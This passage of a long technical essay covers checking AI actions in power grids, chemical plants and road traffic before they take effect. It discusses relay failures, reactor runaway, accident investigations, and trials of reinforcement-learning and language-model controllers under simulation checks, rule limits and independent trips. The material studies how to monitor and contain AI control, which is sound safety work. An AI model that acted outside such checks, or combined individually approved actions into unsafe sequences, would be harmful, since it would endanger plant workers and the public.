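Albustami and Taha have designed a check that accounts for the relays. For each possible event, it calculates the voltage at every relay during the short period before the relay would act. It then identifies which plants would disconnect and looks for a fast control action that would prevent the disconnections. Where a setting is uncertain, the check uses a range of values. If the range is too wide to support a conclusion, it reports that the data are insufficient rather than giving an approval that could be false.

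The check was tested on four standard test grids and on a model with 2,000 buses that reproduces the mechanism of the Iberian cascade. It flagged every event that led to a second disconnection within the relays' time window, and no plant it declared safe then disconnected. However, these results were compared with a more detailed simulation, not with a real grid, so they show that a fast check can match a slower model. Whether that simulation matches the Spanish grid still depends on settings that must be collected from hundreds of plants.

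### AI in the control room

The best-documented uses of AI in transmission grids are advisory. In April 2025, PJM announced that it would work with Google on tools to speed up the review of new power plants' applications to connect to the grid. That summer, California's grid operator was preparing to test a language-model program that reads reports of planned outages, a job its engineers had been doing by hand. None of these tools operates grid equipment. ARIA's programme likewise treats grid dispatch as an area for certified advice.

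Researchers have tested reinforcement learning for grid control, in which a program learns by trial and error in a simulator. In 2020, engineers from a research arm of China's State Grid described a prototype running in the control centre of Jiangsu province. Every five minutes it received a snapshot of the grid and worked out voltage adjustments in less than a second. The French grid operator RTE has run competitions in which programs keep a simulated grid running by switching lines and rerouting power. Several of the best entries used a learned policy to shortlist actions, then simulated each one before choosing.

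That is a small, easy version of a gate. The program checks its action with the same physics that decides the result, so the only errors are in the forecasts. An agent that does well under these conditions has not been tested on a grid that differs from its model, such as one where a relay has the wrong setting.

Researchers have also applied formal proof to grid control, on a small scale. In the 2020 paper *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Andreas Venzke and colleagues studied neural networks that choose how much each power station should produce. They turned each network into linear equations with yes-or-no variables, then found the worst breach of the grid's limits over every demand pattern in a stated range. This breach was up to ten times as large as the worst one found by sampling. The worst breaches tended to lie at the edge of the training data, and training on a wider range reduced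 them.

The proof covers networks for grids of up to 300 buses and uses a simplified power-flow model that leaves out reactive power. It would be useful for approving a scheduling program if something else checks the voltage, but it could not have detected the problem in Spain.

### Approving schedules and switching

A gate can credibly approve generation schedules and line switching as long as the grid stays well away from instability. The power flow equations are sound, sensor readings provide a constant check on them, and reserves cover most forecast errors. The gate can give firm approval for the next few minutes, but its approval for the next day has to be provisional, and it should repeat the check as forecasts and equipment change.

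The Iberian case calls for conditions that ordinary contingency analysis lacks. The gate should require a minimum capacity to absorb and supply reactive power in each region, counting only what plants have delivered in practice. Its list of contingencies should include the loss of groups of plants that the same rise in voltage could disconnect. Where relay settings are unknown, the gate should assume that plants disconnect early.

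The gate also needs to limit the pace of actions. EPRI counts more than a hundred manual switching operations affecting voltage that morning, and warns that rapid switching can outpace the software that checks its effects. An AI system could act far faster than the Spanish operators did. The gate should wait for a new state estimate after each action, unless it has checked the whole sequence in advance.

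An optimiser that minimises cost will run as few conventional plants for voltage support as the rules allow, because running them costs money. On 28 April, with no AI involved, Spain had fewer voltage-controlling plants scheduled than on any other day recorded that year. One had become unavailable the night before, and nobody had replaced it. A gate should treat a schedule like that as outside the model's domain of validity, even if every calculated flow is within its limit, and fall back on a schedule with more of these plants.

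### Approving fast voltage and stability control

A gate does not yet merit as much trust for actions that take effect within seconds as it does for slower ones. It would need accurate settings for thousands of plants and large customers, and NERC's comparison shows that the records fall far short of this. Checks five minutes apart are also far too infrequent. Engineers would have to approve a fast controller before it goes into service, using a proof or simulations that cover a range of conditions, and then confine it to that range.

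Certifying an AI system's actions with a model may be possible for a single battery or solar farm whose owner has tested the real equipment, and for a small isolated grid with few plants. In a large grid, an AI system could recommend settings for engineers to test, or adjust settings within a narrow range that engineers have already tried. It should not be allowed to devise a new stabilising strategy for a whole region based only on a simulation. Better evidence of a model's accuracy would come from recorders at every large plant, automatic reports of changed settings, and checks of the model against measurements after every sizeable disturbance instead of once every two years.

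The fallback needs as much attention as the model. In Spain and Portugal, automatic systems disconnected customers when the frequency fell, as designed, but this could not stop the collapse. Disconnecting customers also reduces the load on the lines, which can raise the voltage further. The relays that disconnected power plants to protect equipment were also a fallback, but they removed the reactive power absorption that the grid needed most. Fast voltage control requires a different fallback, such as reactors that switch in automatically and plants that absorb more reactive power as the voltage rises. The panel recommended both, and neither requires a model of the whole grid.

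## Chemical plants

A chemical plant avoids one of the grid's worst modelling problems, because a single company usually owns all the equipment and can look up or test every setting. The chemistry is the weak point, because a model can match a reactor closely for years and still leave out a reaction that starts a few degrees above the usual temperature.

### Laws and fitted numbers

Engineers build a plant model from balances. If 100 kilograms of liquid enter a vessel each minute and 98 leave, the contents grow by 2 kilograms. Energy follows the same rule:

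heat gained = heat carried in − heat carried out + heat released by reactions − heat removed by cooling

These balances are laws, and they hold equally well in a flask and in a 10,000-litre reactor. But they don't determine how fast a reaction runs. For that, engineers generally use the Arrhenius equation:

k = A exp(−E/RT)

Here k is the rate coefficient, T the absolute temperature and R the gas constant. E is the activation energy, which determines how steeply the rate climbs with temperature. Chemists fit A and E to laboratory measurements. Engineers also fit the rate at which heat passes through the vessel wall and how liquids in a mixture affect each other's boiling. Fitted numbers are reliable only in conditions like those of the measurements, and the energy balance includes only the reactions that somebody has listed.

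*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) describes a simulated plant that turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen and then purifies the acetone by distillation. The model has 113 variables. Balance equations determine how 41 of them change over time, and the other 72 are calculated at each instant from the properties of the mixtures and equipment. The acetone balance closes to within 0.01 kilomoles per hour. However, the simulated reaction runs in a liquid at about 63°C, whereas industrial plants normally run it in a gas at much higher temperatures. Vyas and Mercangöz deliberately changed the reaction rate to create a convenient test case. A model can therefore conserve mass and energy almost perfectly and still not match the chemistry of industrial plants.

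### Control by repeated prediction

Many large plants already let a model choose their settings, using a method called model predictive control. At regular intervals, often about once a minute, the controller measures the plant and predicts how temperatures, pressures and levels would respond to different sequences of future moves. It then picks the sequence that minimises a cost such as

Σ (y − target)² + λ Σ (Δu)²

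where y is the predicted measurement, Δu is the change in a valve or other setting at each step, and λ is a penalty that discourages large moves. The controller considers only sequences that keep every prediction and every valve within its limits. It applies the first move, discards the rest, measures again and repeats the calculation.

This repetition makes the method tolerant of a poor model. Suppose that, in the model, opening a valve by 1% warms a vessel by 2 degrees, but the true figure is 3. To gain 6 degrees, the controller opens the valve by 3%, and the vessel warms by 9. Because its prediction was 3 degrees too low, the controller adds 3 to its later predictions and closes the valve by 1.5%. That leaves the vessel 4.5 degrees above its starting point. Later moves bring it to 6.75, then 5.6, and eventually to exactly 6, although the valve's effect is 50% stronger than the model assumes.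 The swings would persist or grow only if the true effect were at least twice the modelled one.

A gate can't rely on this correction, because it has to approve each action in advance. If the limit had been 7 degrees above the starting point, the first move would have exceeded it before any feedback arrived. Years of smooth control are therefore weak evidence that a model can be used to approve actions. Better evidence comes from saving the model's predictions before the controller corrects them, then comparing them with what happened.

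Feedback can also hide changes in the plant. In one of Vyas and Mercangöz's tests, the cooling water became 3 degrees warmer. An ordinary feedback controller compensated by opening the cooling valve from about 60% to 69%, so the pressure in the distillation column moved by at most 0.011 bar. Anyone watching only the pressure would hardly have noticed that the plant had lost part of its spare cooling.

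Real plants also change slowly as catalysts lose activity, deposits build up on heat exchangers, valves wear and suppliers send different raw materials. A model fitted when the controller was new gradually stops matching the plant, and engineers have to repeat their tests. Operators may also switch off the parts of a controller they no longer trust. In *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, Alhazmi (2026), of the Saudi chemical company SABIC, notes that composition analysers are often out of service in routine operation and that operators often leave advanced control loops in manual. Alhazmi simulated the effect on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard test plant. With the advanced loops off, 15 of 39 simulated runs ended in a trip (an automatic shutdown), compared with none when the loops were on.

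### How a reactor runs away

Many reactions release heat, and heat makes them faster. Consider a reactor at 350 K (77°C) with an activation energy of 100 kilojoules per mole and a cooling jacket at 330 K, which removes heat exactly as fast as the reaction releases it. If the reactor warms to 360 K, the heat release multiplies by

exp[(100,000/8.314) × (1/350 − 1/360)] ≈ 2.6

Cooling is proportional to the temperature difference between the reactor and its jacket, so when that difference grows from 20 to 30 degrees, cooling increases by only half. The reactor then heats itself faster and faster until the reactants run out, something relieves the pressure, or the vessel bursts.

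A controller prevents this by cooling the jacket as soon as the temperature drifts. Suppose it can bring the jacket down to 310 K. In multiples of the heat released at 350 K, the balance is then:

| Reactor temperature | Heat released | Maximum cooling |
|---|---|---|
| 350 K | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 355 K | 1.6 | 2.25 |
| 358 K | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| 360 K | 2.6 | 2.5 |

The two curves cross at about 359.5 K, and above that temperature no valve setting can stop the runaway. If a thermometer reads 2 degrees too low in normal running, the reactor is at 352 K instead of 350 K and still has plenty of spare cooling. With the same error at a reading of 358 K, the reactor is already above the crossing point, at 360 K, but a gate that relies on the thermometer still calculates that there is spare cooling.

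Suppose deposits in the jacket cut heat transfer by a quarter. The controller compensates by running the jacket at about 323 K instead of 330 K, and the reactor stays at 350 K. But the point of no return drops to about 355.5 K, so a gate that assumes a clean jacket would put it 4 degrees too high. A true activation energy 10% above the fitted one would lower the point of no return by only about 1 degree. The gate can detect the deposits if it keeps recalculating heat transfer from the jacket temperature. A real jacket also takes time to cool, which lowers the point of no return further.

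### Three decades of accidents

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002) covers 167 serious accidents involving uncontrolled chemical reactions in the United States between January 1980 and June 2001. Forty-eight of them killed a total of 108 people. Runaway reactions accounted for 35% of the accidents, and the mixing of incompatible chemicals for 36%. Only a quarter of the accidents involved reaction vessels. Most of the others began in storage tanks and other equipment, which a model of the reactor alone would leave out.

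More than 90% of the accidents in the study involved hazards already described in publicly available literature. In most cases, chemists knew about the missing mechanism, but the people running the plant may not have. A thorough literature search is an inexpensive way to correct that kind of structural error, and AI could do much of the work. The study can't be used to estimate how often plant models fail, because it counted only accidents, and the sources gave causes and lessons for only 20% of them. Where investigators had some information on causes, more than 60% of accidents involved poor identification or evaluation of hazards.

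An explosion in Jacksonville, Florida, on 19 December 2007 is a clear case of structural error. It killed four people, injured 32 and destroyed T2 Laboratories, a small company that made a petrol additive. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) concludes that the reactor probably lost cooling while sodium metal was reacting with an organic compound in the first step of the process. The reaction ran away, and the contents became so hot that the sodium also reacted with the solvent.

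That second reaction begins above 199°C. One of the owners, a chemist, had run about 110 test batches in a one-litre reactor, but never above 193°C, so none of them triggered it. When the board's contractor heated the same mixture in a sealed cell, the second reaction raised the temperature by 1,300°C per minute and the pressure by nearly 37 bar per second.

The company also drew the wrong conclusion about cooling from the small reactor, which needed no cooling and sometimes had to be heated. The production reactor held about 9,300 litres. A vessel of that size and the same shape as the test reactor has roughly one twenty-first as much wall area per litre, so heat escapes much more slowly. The same energy balance applies at both sizes, but with a different heat-transfer figure.

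Three of T2's first ten full-size batches overheated unexpectedly, but the owners adjusted the recipe each time instead of stopping to find the cause. At batch 42 they increased the batch size by a third, with no recorded analysis of the extra heat. Batch 175 exploded. The 174 earlier batches were poor evidence of safety because they showed little about how the reaction would behave at temperatures they had not reached. Even if every batch carried the same risk, 174 without an explosion would show with 95% confidence only that the risk was below about 1.7% per batch. At three batches a week, a 1.7% risk would mean an average of more than two explosions a year.

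The explosions at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005 involved a state error. Workers restarting a unit overfilled a distillation tower. Sixteen minutes before the explosions, the liquid in the tower was 158 feet deep, but the control system showed 7.9 feet. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), relief valves then opened and flammable liquid shot out of a vent stack that had no flare. The explosions and fires killed 15 people and injured 180.

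The normal liquid level in the tower was 6.5 feet. Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* reports that the level transmitter was calibrated from data sheets that had probably not been updated since 1975. The transmitter covered only the bottom of the tower and inferred the level from buoyancy. Once it was fully submerged, its reading depended on the liquid's density instead of its depth. As the liquid warmed and became less dense, the displayed level fell while the tower continued to fill.

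A gate with a perfect model of the tower would still have approved more feed if the model had started from the false level reading of 7.9 feet. A simple mass balance could have exposed the error, because far more liquid had entered the tower than had left it. But the operator's screen showed only the product leaving the unit, not the liquid being added. This state error would have misled a gate, but it does not fully explain the accident, which the U.S. Chemical Safety Board blamed on "organizational and safety deficiencies at all levels of the BP Corporation".

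### Protection that does not use the optimiser's model

Plant designers assume that controllers will sometimes fail, so they add separate layers of protection. Alarms prompt operators to act. If that fails, a safety instrumented system with its own sensors and logic trips the plant, closing valves or stopping pumps when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. Relief valves and rupture disks open under the pressure itself, without any computer.

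The international standard IEC 61511 covers the design, testing and maintenance of safety instrumented systems. It grades each safety function by how often the function may fail when needed. The second of the four grades allows one failure in every 100 to 1,000 demands.

The layers protect best when they fail independently. Suppose a dangerous upset happens once a year, operators miss one in ten, and the trip and the relief valve each fail one time in 100. If these failures are independent, an accident happens about once in 100,000 years. But if the trip and the controller use the same transmitter, the trip gives no protection against upsets caused by a fault in that transmitter. If such faults caused all the upsets, an accident would happen about once in 1,000 years.

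A trip that used the optimiser's model could fail just when the optimiser made a mistake, because both would depend on the same flaws in the model. A fixed limit is also easier to test, since a technician can feed in a false high reading and check that the valve closes. Engineers can then retune the optimiser every month without reapproving the trip.

Separate safety hardware can still share a mistaken assumption with the process it protects. Neither T2's recipe nor its relief system allowed for a runaway reaction. The reactor had a rupture disk, but employees said the company had sized it for the hydrogen that the process gave off in normal operation. The disk was set to burst at 400 pounds per square inch, and the board found that a disk of any size with that setting would probably not have saved the reactor once the second reaction began. A setting of 75 would probably have released the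 pressure in time. At Texas City, the relief valves opened, but they sent the liquid to a stack that released it near people.

### Reinforcement learning on a working column

AI has directly controlled part of a chemical plant since 2022. The plant, in Yokkaichi, Japan, now belongs to ENEOS Materials and makes butadiene for synthetic rubber. Conventional controllers had not managed to keep the liquid level in a distillation column steady while using as much waste heat as possible, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes. Yokogawa (2023), which supplied the AI controller, reports that the controller ran the column for 35 days in January and February 2022. ENEOS formally adopted it after a further trial lasting most of a year. Steam use was 40% lower than under manual control.

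The controller uses reinforcement learning. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* explains that it trained on a simulator rather than on the plant, and that operators then typed its suggestions into the control system themselves. This stage lasted six months, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, before the AI moved the valves directly. Rule-based limits restricted its actions, the existing alarms and trips stayed on, and operators could switch back to ordinary control. During the 35 days, several operators phoned a manager to ask whether they could switch back, because the AI was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of.

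At a 2026 conference, an ENEOS manager reported that the controller had run for more than four years without problems related to its model. This is good evidence that AI can do a narrow job reliably, although all of it comes from the supplier and the customer, and Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage. It is weaker evidence about how a model's performance changes over time. Yokogawa said in 2023 that the same control model could stay in use after maintenance work had altered the plant, but later reported that a new, more stable version had taken over in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown.

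At ENEOS, engineers approved the controller in advance and then relied on fixed limits to contain it, rather than using a gate that simulates every action. This suits a column where a wrong move usually shows up as a drifting level that operators can correct. The plant's staff would like to use the method for polymerisation next, but expect that to be difficult.

Yokogawa has since installed a larger system at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several AI agents jointly control the removal of acidic gases. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* describes a similar approach, in which the agents were trained on a simulator, introduced in three phases and used with the plant's existing safety functions. According to Cook (2025), the plant has used 10% to 15% less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the gases) and about 5% less power.

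### Language models as plant operators

Researchers have mostly tested language-model agents on simulated plants. In an early example, Vyas and Mercangöz (*Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, 2025) let agents control a process directly and plan recoveries from faults, using a simulation to check each step of the plans. The language-model controller performed about as well as a conventional feedback controller.

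The 2026 experiments gave the agents a more limited role. In OperAItor, an agent can change targets within set ranges, start a standby pump or reduce production, but it can't move valves at will or override any of the plant's 11 automatic trips. Vyas and Mercangöz simulated 20 combinations of faults, 18 of which stopped the plant when no agent intervened. They then compared several ways of checking the agent's proposals. The table gives the number of plant stops for two small language models, which had somewhat different rules about when to act.

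| Check on proposed actions | GPT-5 nano | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the command can be carried out | 9 | 13 |
| Second language model as judge | 11 | 15 |
| Simulation of the next 30 minutes | 5 | 12 |
| Fixed rules on evidence, authority and procedure | 5 | 7 |
| Fixed rules plus simulation | 6 | 9 |

The language-model judge worsened results for both models. Simulation helped GPT-5 nano a lot, but no more than the fixed rules, which involve no prediction. With another model, Mistral 7B, the plant stopped seven times whichever check was used. Each combination ran only once, so a difference of one or two stops means little.

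Simulation helped with one fault, in which a drum of liquid was leaking. An unchecked agent lowered the target level, which drained the drum faster. The plant stopped after about 23 minutes, compared with 46 when no agent intervened. With simulation, the agent reduced production instead, and the drum held enough liquid until the leak ended. For four faults involving a loss of condenser cooling, Vyas and Mercangöz found that no single action they tried would have kept the plant within its limits. A gate needs to detect such cases early and start a controlled shutdown.

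The simulator that checked the actions was an exact copy of the simulated plant, so these results don't measure the effect of model error. The simulated plant was also paused while the agent and the checker worked. A decision checked by simulation took about two minutes on average with GPT-5 nano and nearly seven with Mistral. After one pump failure, the plant stopped in just under seven minutes, and the monitoring system needed two of those minutes to confirm a fault of this kind, so on a running plant with the same hardware, Mistral's answer would have come too late.

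Alhazmi gave language models similarly limited powers over the Tennessee Eastman plant, again with an exact copy for checking. The models could change nine targets, switch on control loops that engineers had designed, start approved procedures or shut the plant down. The copy simulated the next six hours to check each proposed change of targets or control loops. Only three of 156 runs ended in a trip. In all three, each action that took effect had passed the check, but together the actions overfilled or drained the same vessel. The trips came between about 12 and 22 hours into the run, so the six-hour window was too short to show the outcome of the whole sequence.

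The language models also intervened in 40 of 60 runs that the basic controllers would have handled alone, and one of these interventions caused a trip. Conventional advanced control had no trips and produced more than any of the language models. When Alhazmi removed the check from the main model's runs, the model still avoided every trip, so that model's benefit came from something other than the check, perhaps the limited set of safe actions.

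As in data networks, the last check has to come just before an action takes effect. *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues, 2026) tested where that check should run, using industrial cells, not chemical plants. When the check used a copy of the equipment's state, an approved command could still go through if an operator paused the equipment just after the check. Only a check inside the controller that held the real state prevented this. A chemical plant's gate should likewise leave its final check to the controller that holds the real state.

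### Continuous plants near familiar conditions

A gate can credibly approve modest changes to temperatures, flows and production rates in a continuous plant that stays within conditions where it has already run. In these conditions the balances are sound, the fitted numbers come from similar operation, and the plant supplies new measurements continuously. Approval of a slow change can reasonably cover several hours if the gate rechecks it at every step.

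The gate should test the model's uncorrected predictions against recent data and track signs of lost capacity, such as a colder jacket or a wider valve opening. It should block an action if the mass balance contradicts a level reading. It has to simulate a series of moves as a whole, even if each move looks harmless, and the simulation has to cover the time the slowest vessel takes to fill or drain.

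Alhazmi recommends blocking any intervention when the plant is predicted to stay within its limits and targets without one. This would prevent many unnecessary interventions, but it could make the AI much less useful. In a small pilot, a cautious gate reduced the share of time that the AI ran the plant without handing over to an operator from 100% to about 41%. For a job like the one at ENEOS, handing over has little downside because ordinary control is still available. Where the only fallback is an emergency shutdown, the gate must act earlier, because stopping and restarting a plant has its own dangers.

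### Batches, start-ups and new chemistry

A batch reactor passes through a range of temperatures and compositions every time it runs, so there is no single operating point to stay near. A gate can still approve a familiar recipe, provided that engineers have tested what happens when cooling fails at the worst moment. The energy balance gives an upper limit on the temperature even if nobody knows how fast the reaction would run:

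maximum temperature = starting temperature + unreleased heat / heat capacity

Suppose the ingredients can still release 300 kilojoules per kilogram, and each kilogram takes 2 kilojoules to warm by one degree. A batch at 350 K could then reach 500 K, so laboratory tests must go at least that high. If they reveal another dangerous reaction at 450 K, the gate should reject the recipe. A safer version might add one ingredient slowly, so that the unreacted ingredients in the batch can never release more than a third of that heat, which would lower the maximum to 400 K. This approach protects against errors in the reaction rate, but it works only if the tests find every reaction that can start below the calculated maximum. A larger batch needs a new check of cooling and pressure relief even if the recipe is the same.

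Start-up needs more caution than normal operation. Vessels fill, liquids change density and instruments may be outside their working range, and there is far less data from past start-ups than from normal operation. A gate could approve an established procedure one step at a time, using independent measurements to confirm the level and temperature before each step. It should not let an AI system devise a faster sequence based on a model fitted to normal operation.

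For new chemistry, a plant model can't support approval until laboratory tests have checked for unwanted reactions beyond the intended temperatures. An AI system can first search the literature for known hazards, but that may not be enough. The board searched and found no published information on the reactive hazards of making T2's product, and a test in a sealed cell was needed to show how violent the second reaction was.

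## Road traffic

If a city gives one road more green time, some drivers switch to it and use up part of the improvement. Traffic models therefore have to predict people's decisions as well as the movement of vehicles, and their predictions are more accurate over shorter periods. Forecasts of how many vehicles will use a planned road are often wrong by a fifth or more. Simulations of the next hour are more accurate, but engineers can rarely test them on actions nobody has tried. Over a few seconds, physics limits what any driver can do, so a car's computer can prove a manoeuvre safe under a short list of assumptions.

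### Demand over years

Before widening a road, planners estimate how many trips people will make, where they will go, whether they will drive and which route they will choose. These estimates depend on forecasts of population, employment and fuel prices.

*How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl, 2013, first published in 2005) compared forecasts with traffic counts for 183 road projects completed between 1969 and 1998. Traffic in the opening year averaged 9.5% above the forecast, but the errors varied much more widely, with a standard deviation of 44.3 percentage points. Half the forecasts were wrong by more than 20%, and a quarter by more than 40%. Accuracy did not improve over the 30 years.

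In Denmark, the typical error in traffic forecasts rose from 3% to 55% within about a decade. Forecasters had fitted their models to the years of the 1970s oil crises, when traffic fell, and treated the fall as permanent. Traffic boomed again in the 1980s, but they kept this assumption even after traffic counts had contradicted it.

The newer record is better. National Academies' *Traffic Forecasting Accuracy Assessment Research* (2020), also called NCHRP Report 934, covers 1,291 projects in six American states and four European countries, about 90% of which opened in 2003 or later. Traffic averaged 5.6% below forecast. Nine out of ten results fell between 38% below and 37% above. The average error in either direction was about 17%, compared with about 28% in the 1990s, according to McCahill (2019), in *How reliable are traffic forecasts?*

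Better methods may explain part of this improvement, but the later projects also include many routine resurfacing jobs, for which planners could start from a count of existing traffic. The 2008 recession explains most of the average shortfall. Adjusting for the extra unemployment puts average traffic about 1% above forecast, but the spread remains as wide as before.

If a gate could approve a road design only when traffic would stay within the road's capacity in 95% of cases, the newer record implies that the road would need about 37% more capacity than the forecast traffic requires. The figure rises to about 82% with the older record, if the errors were roughly normal.

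Some decisions, such as how many lanes a road needs, require less precision because roads are built in whole lanes. On about 95% of the road segments in the newer study, the forecast and the actual traffic required the same number of lanes. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some projects, such as resurfacing, were never going to change the number of lanes. The National Academies also found that forecasts were more accurate for freeways than for smaller roads.

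Choosing the scheme with the best forecast tends to favour overoptimistic forecasts, with or without an AI system. Passenger numbers averaged 51% below forecast on 25 rail projects analysed by Flyvbjerg and colleagues. They suspect that promoters exaggerated demand to win approval. Selection could explain part of the shortfall even if every forecaster were honest, because governments are more likely to build the lines with the highest forecasts.

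### Simulating the next hour

To predict the effect of new signal timings, engineers often use a microsimulation, in which a computer moves each vehicle separately in steps of a fraction of a second. Each simulated driver follows rules for choosing speeds and changing lanes. A common rule for following another car is

minimum gap = standstill distance + following time × speed

With a typical gap of 1.5 metres when stopped, plus 0.9 seconds of travel when moving, a simulated driver at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) keeps at least 28.5 metres from the car in front. Random numbers make some drivers more aggressive than others.

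Engineers adjust these settings until the simulated flows, journey times and queues resemble the real ones. TxDOT's *Calibration*, part of the Texas transport department's guidance, lists the adjustable settings in several simulators. One is how long a vehicle may wait for a gap in the next lane before the program deletes it. Deleting the vehicle keeps it from blocking the whole simulated road, although a real vehicle would still be there.

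The usual test of the result is the GEH statistic, which carries the initials of Geoffrey E. Havers, a London transport planner who devised it in the 1970s:

GEH = √(2(M − C)² / (M + C))

The GEH statistic measures the gap between modelled and counted traffic. It equals √(2(M − C)² / (M + C)), where M is the modelled flow and C is the counted flow, both in vehicles per hour. British government guidance, *TAG Unit M3.1 Highway Assignment Modelling*, recommends a GEH below 5 in more than 85% of cases. If the model has 1,100 vehicles an hour on a road where people counted 1,000, the GEH is about 3.1, so the road passes. Any modelled flow from about 848 to 1,164 would also pass. On a street with only 100 vehicles an hour, a modelled flow of 156 would pass, because GEH allows larger percentage errors at low flows, where an extra car a minute rarely matters.

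But an error that passes the test can matter a lot at a junction near its capacity. The formula treats M and C alike, so a model with 1,000 vehicles where the true flow is 1,100 also scores 3.1. If the junction can handle 1,050 an hour, every simulated car gets through, while the real queue grows by 50 cars an hour. At 7 metres per car, the queue is 350 metres longer after an hour and may reach back onto a motorway.

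Some agencies are stricter, such as the Texas Department of Transportation, which recommends a GEH below 3 on state roads for projects outside federal review. US federal guidelines dropped the statistic in 2019. Under them, engineers now compare the simulation with one representative real day, because an average of several days may not resemble any actual day. They calculate how much conditions vary among similar days, and 95% of the simulated values must fall within two standard deviations of the chosen day, with about two-thirds within one. This tests whether queues form and clear at the right times, which an hourly total can't show.

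### Why matching the counts proves little

A model may match the traffic counts only because engineers adjusted it, for example by changing the table of trips between districts until the modelled flows fit. Many tables produce the same flows, because a count of cars on a bridge doesn't show where the drivers are going. The British guidance therefore limits how far modellers may alter the table. It also bars them from claiming that a model is fit for purpose merely because it meets the numerical standards.

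Even with the right table, the model has to predict how drivers will respond to a change. Suppose 2,000 drivers an hour choose between a main road and a side road. The main road takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 100 drivers on it, and the side road takes 15 minutes plus one for every 100. Drivers settle at 1,250 on the main road and 750 on the side road, because both routes then take 22.5 minutes. A new signal plan cuts the main road's time by 4 minutes at any level of traffic.

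A model with fixed routes predicts that the main road will take 18.5 minutes under the new plan. In reality, drivers switch routes until 1,450 cars an hour use the main road and both routes take 20.5 minutes. The fixed-route model matches the original traffic counts as well as a model that lets drivers switch, but it predicts twice the real time saving on the main road and leaves out the 200 extra cars an hour. If the next junction can take only 1,400 cars an hour, the new plan creates a queue there that the fixed-route model can't predict.

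Because drivers reroute, a road improvement can even make journeys longer. The mathematician Dietrich Braess described this paradox in 1968. In a textbook example, 4,000 drivers divide equally between two routes that each take 65 minutes. When a shortcut that takes no time to drive is added, everyone ends up on the same two congested stretches, and the journey rises to 80 minutes. No driver can save time by being the only one to return to an old route.

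A better test of a gate's model would be to predict the effect of a past signal change using only data from before the change. Engineers should allow time for drivers to adjust, since traffic in the first week may be very different from traffic two months later.

### AI signal control in simulation and on the street

Learned signal controllers often do very well in simulation. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) reports an average delay of 27 seconds per vehicle in medium traffic with a learned controller. The delay was 51 seconds with fixed timings and 42 seconds with actuated control, which extends or ends green lights when detectors sense vehicles.

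The size of the gain depends heavily on the comparison. In *Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Signalized Traffic Corridor Control*, Shuvo, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) simulated a corridor in Coral Gables, Florida, and found that learned control produced 4.9% to 19.9% less delay than modern actuated control. In *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a learned controller for seven simulated junctions cut travel time by 24% in one direction. It did about as well as the existing signals in the evening peak direction, which engineers had mainly favoured when coordinating those signals.

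Field trials are less common, but some have gone well. In 2012, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested a system called Surtrac at nine junctions in Pittsburgh. Each junction planned its green times from the vehicles it detected and sent its expected outflow to neighbouring junctions. Travel times fell by about 25% and waiting times by about 40%. In Richardson, Texas, cooperating software agents cut average delay by about 40% at three major junctions. Neither system is a reinforcement-learning controller like those simulated above, so these results do not show that those controllers would work as well on real roads.

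These reductions are as large as many simulated ones and are good evidence that computers can improve on existing timings. They are weaker evidence that a new plan can be approved by simulation, because part of any gain may come from replacing an outdated plan, and a good average doesn't rule out a dangerous queue on one approach to a junction. Recording a forecast of the delay before each trial and comparing it with the measured delay would be more useful to a gate's designers.

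*Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee et al., 2026) measured what happens when conditions differ from those in training. The researchers trained controllers in one simulator and tested them in a second that stood in for the real world. The two simulators matched closely until the researchers introduced mismatches, one kind at a time, on ten road networks modelled on places in the United States, Germany and China. Noisy or failed detectors produced state errors, while different driving behaviour and delayed signal changes produced structural errors. In another set of tests, the city's goals included emissions, safety or fairness considerations that the training objective had left out.

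Performance fell under every kind of mismatch. Delay reduced it most. The controller made a decision every 10 seconds, but the lights changed 20 to 60 seconds later. Delay was also among the easiest mismatches to correct, by predicting the traffic for when the lights would change. For detectors, driving behaviour and objectives, a correction that improved performance in one network could reduce it in another. When detectors failed, even the best correction often made performance worse. The study left out pedestrians and tested each mismatch separately, but a real street can have several mismatches at once.

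Real signal programs forbid many of the direct switches between green phases, about 43% under some of the tested rules. One successful correction was a filter that replaced each forbidden switch the controller requested with its next-best permitted choice. The filter enforced the rules and also reduced delays.

### A safety monitor without a traffic model

Traffic signals have long had a separate protection against their most dangerous mistake, showing green to two streams of traffic that cross. In the roadside cabinet, a controller chooses the lights, and a malfunction monitoring unit, often called a conflict monitor, guards against this mistake. *Traffic Signal Program Handbook* (Balke, Sunkari and colleagues, 2023) describes the monitor as a standard part of the cabinet.

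The monitor measures the electrical signals that go to the lamps and compares them with a list of signals that may be green together. A common type watches 16 channels, which form only 120 pairs, so an engineer can check every entry. If a forbidden pair stays on for about half a second, the monitor overrides the controller and makes the lights flash. TxDOT's *Traffic Signals Manual* specifies flashing red in every direction, which means drivers must stop and take turns. The lights keep flashing until a technician repairs the fault, as Jefferson County's *Knowledge Base* explains.

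The monitor checks what the lamps are doing, so it needs no traffic forecast and works equally well whether an old timer, a learned controller or an attacker chose the lights. It is the closest equivalent on the roads to the fixed trips in a chemical plant.

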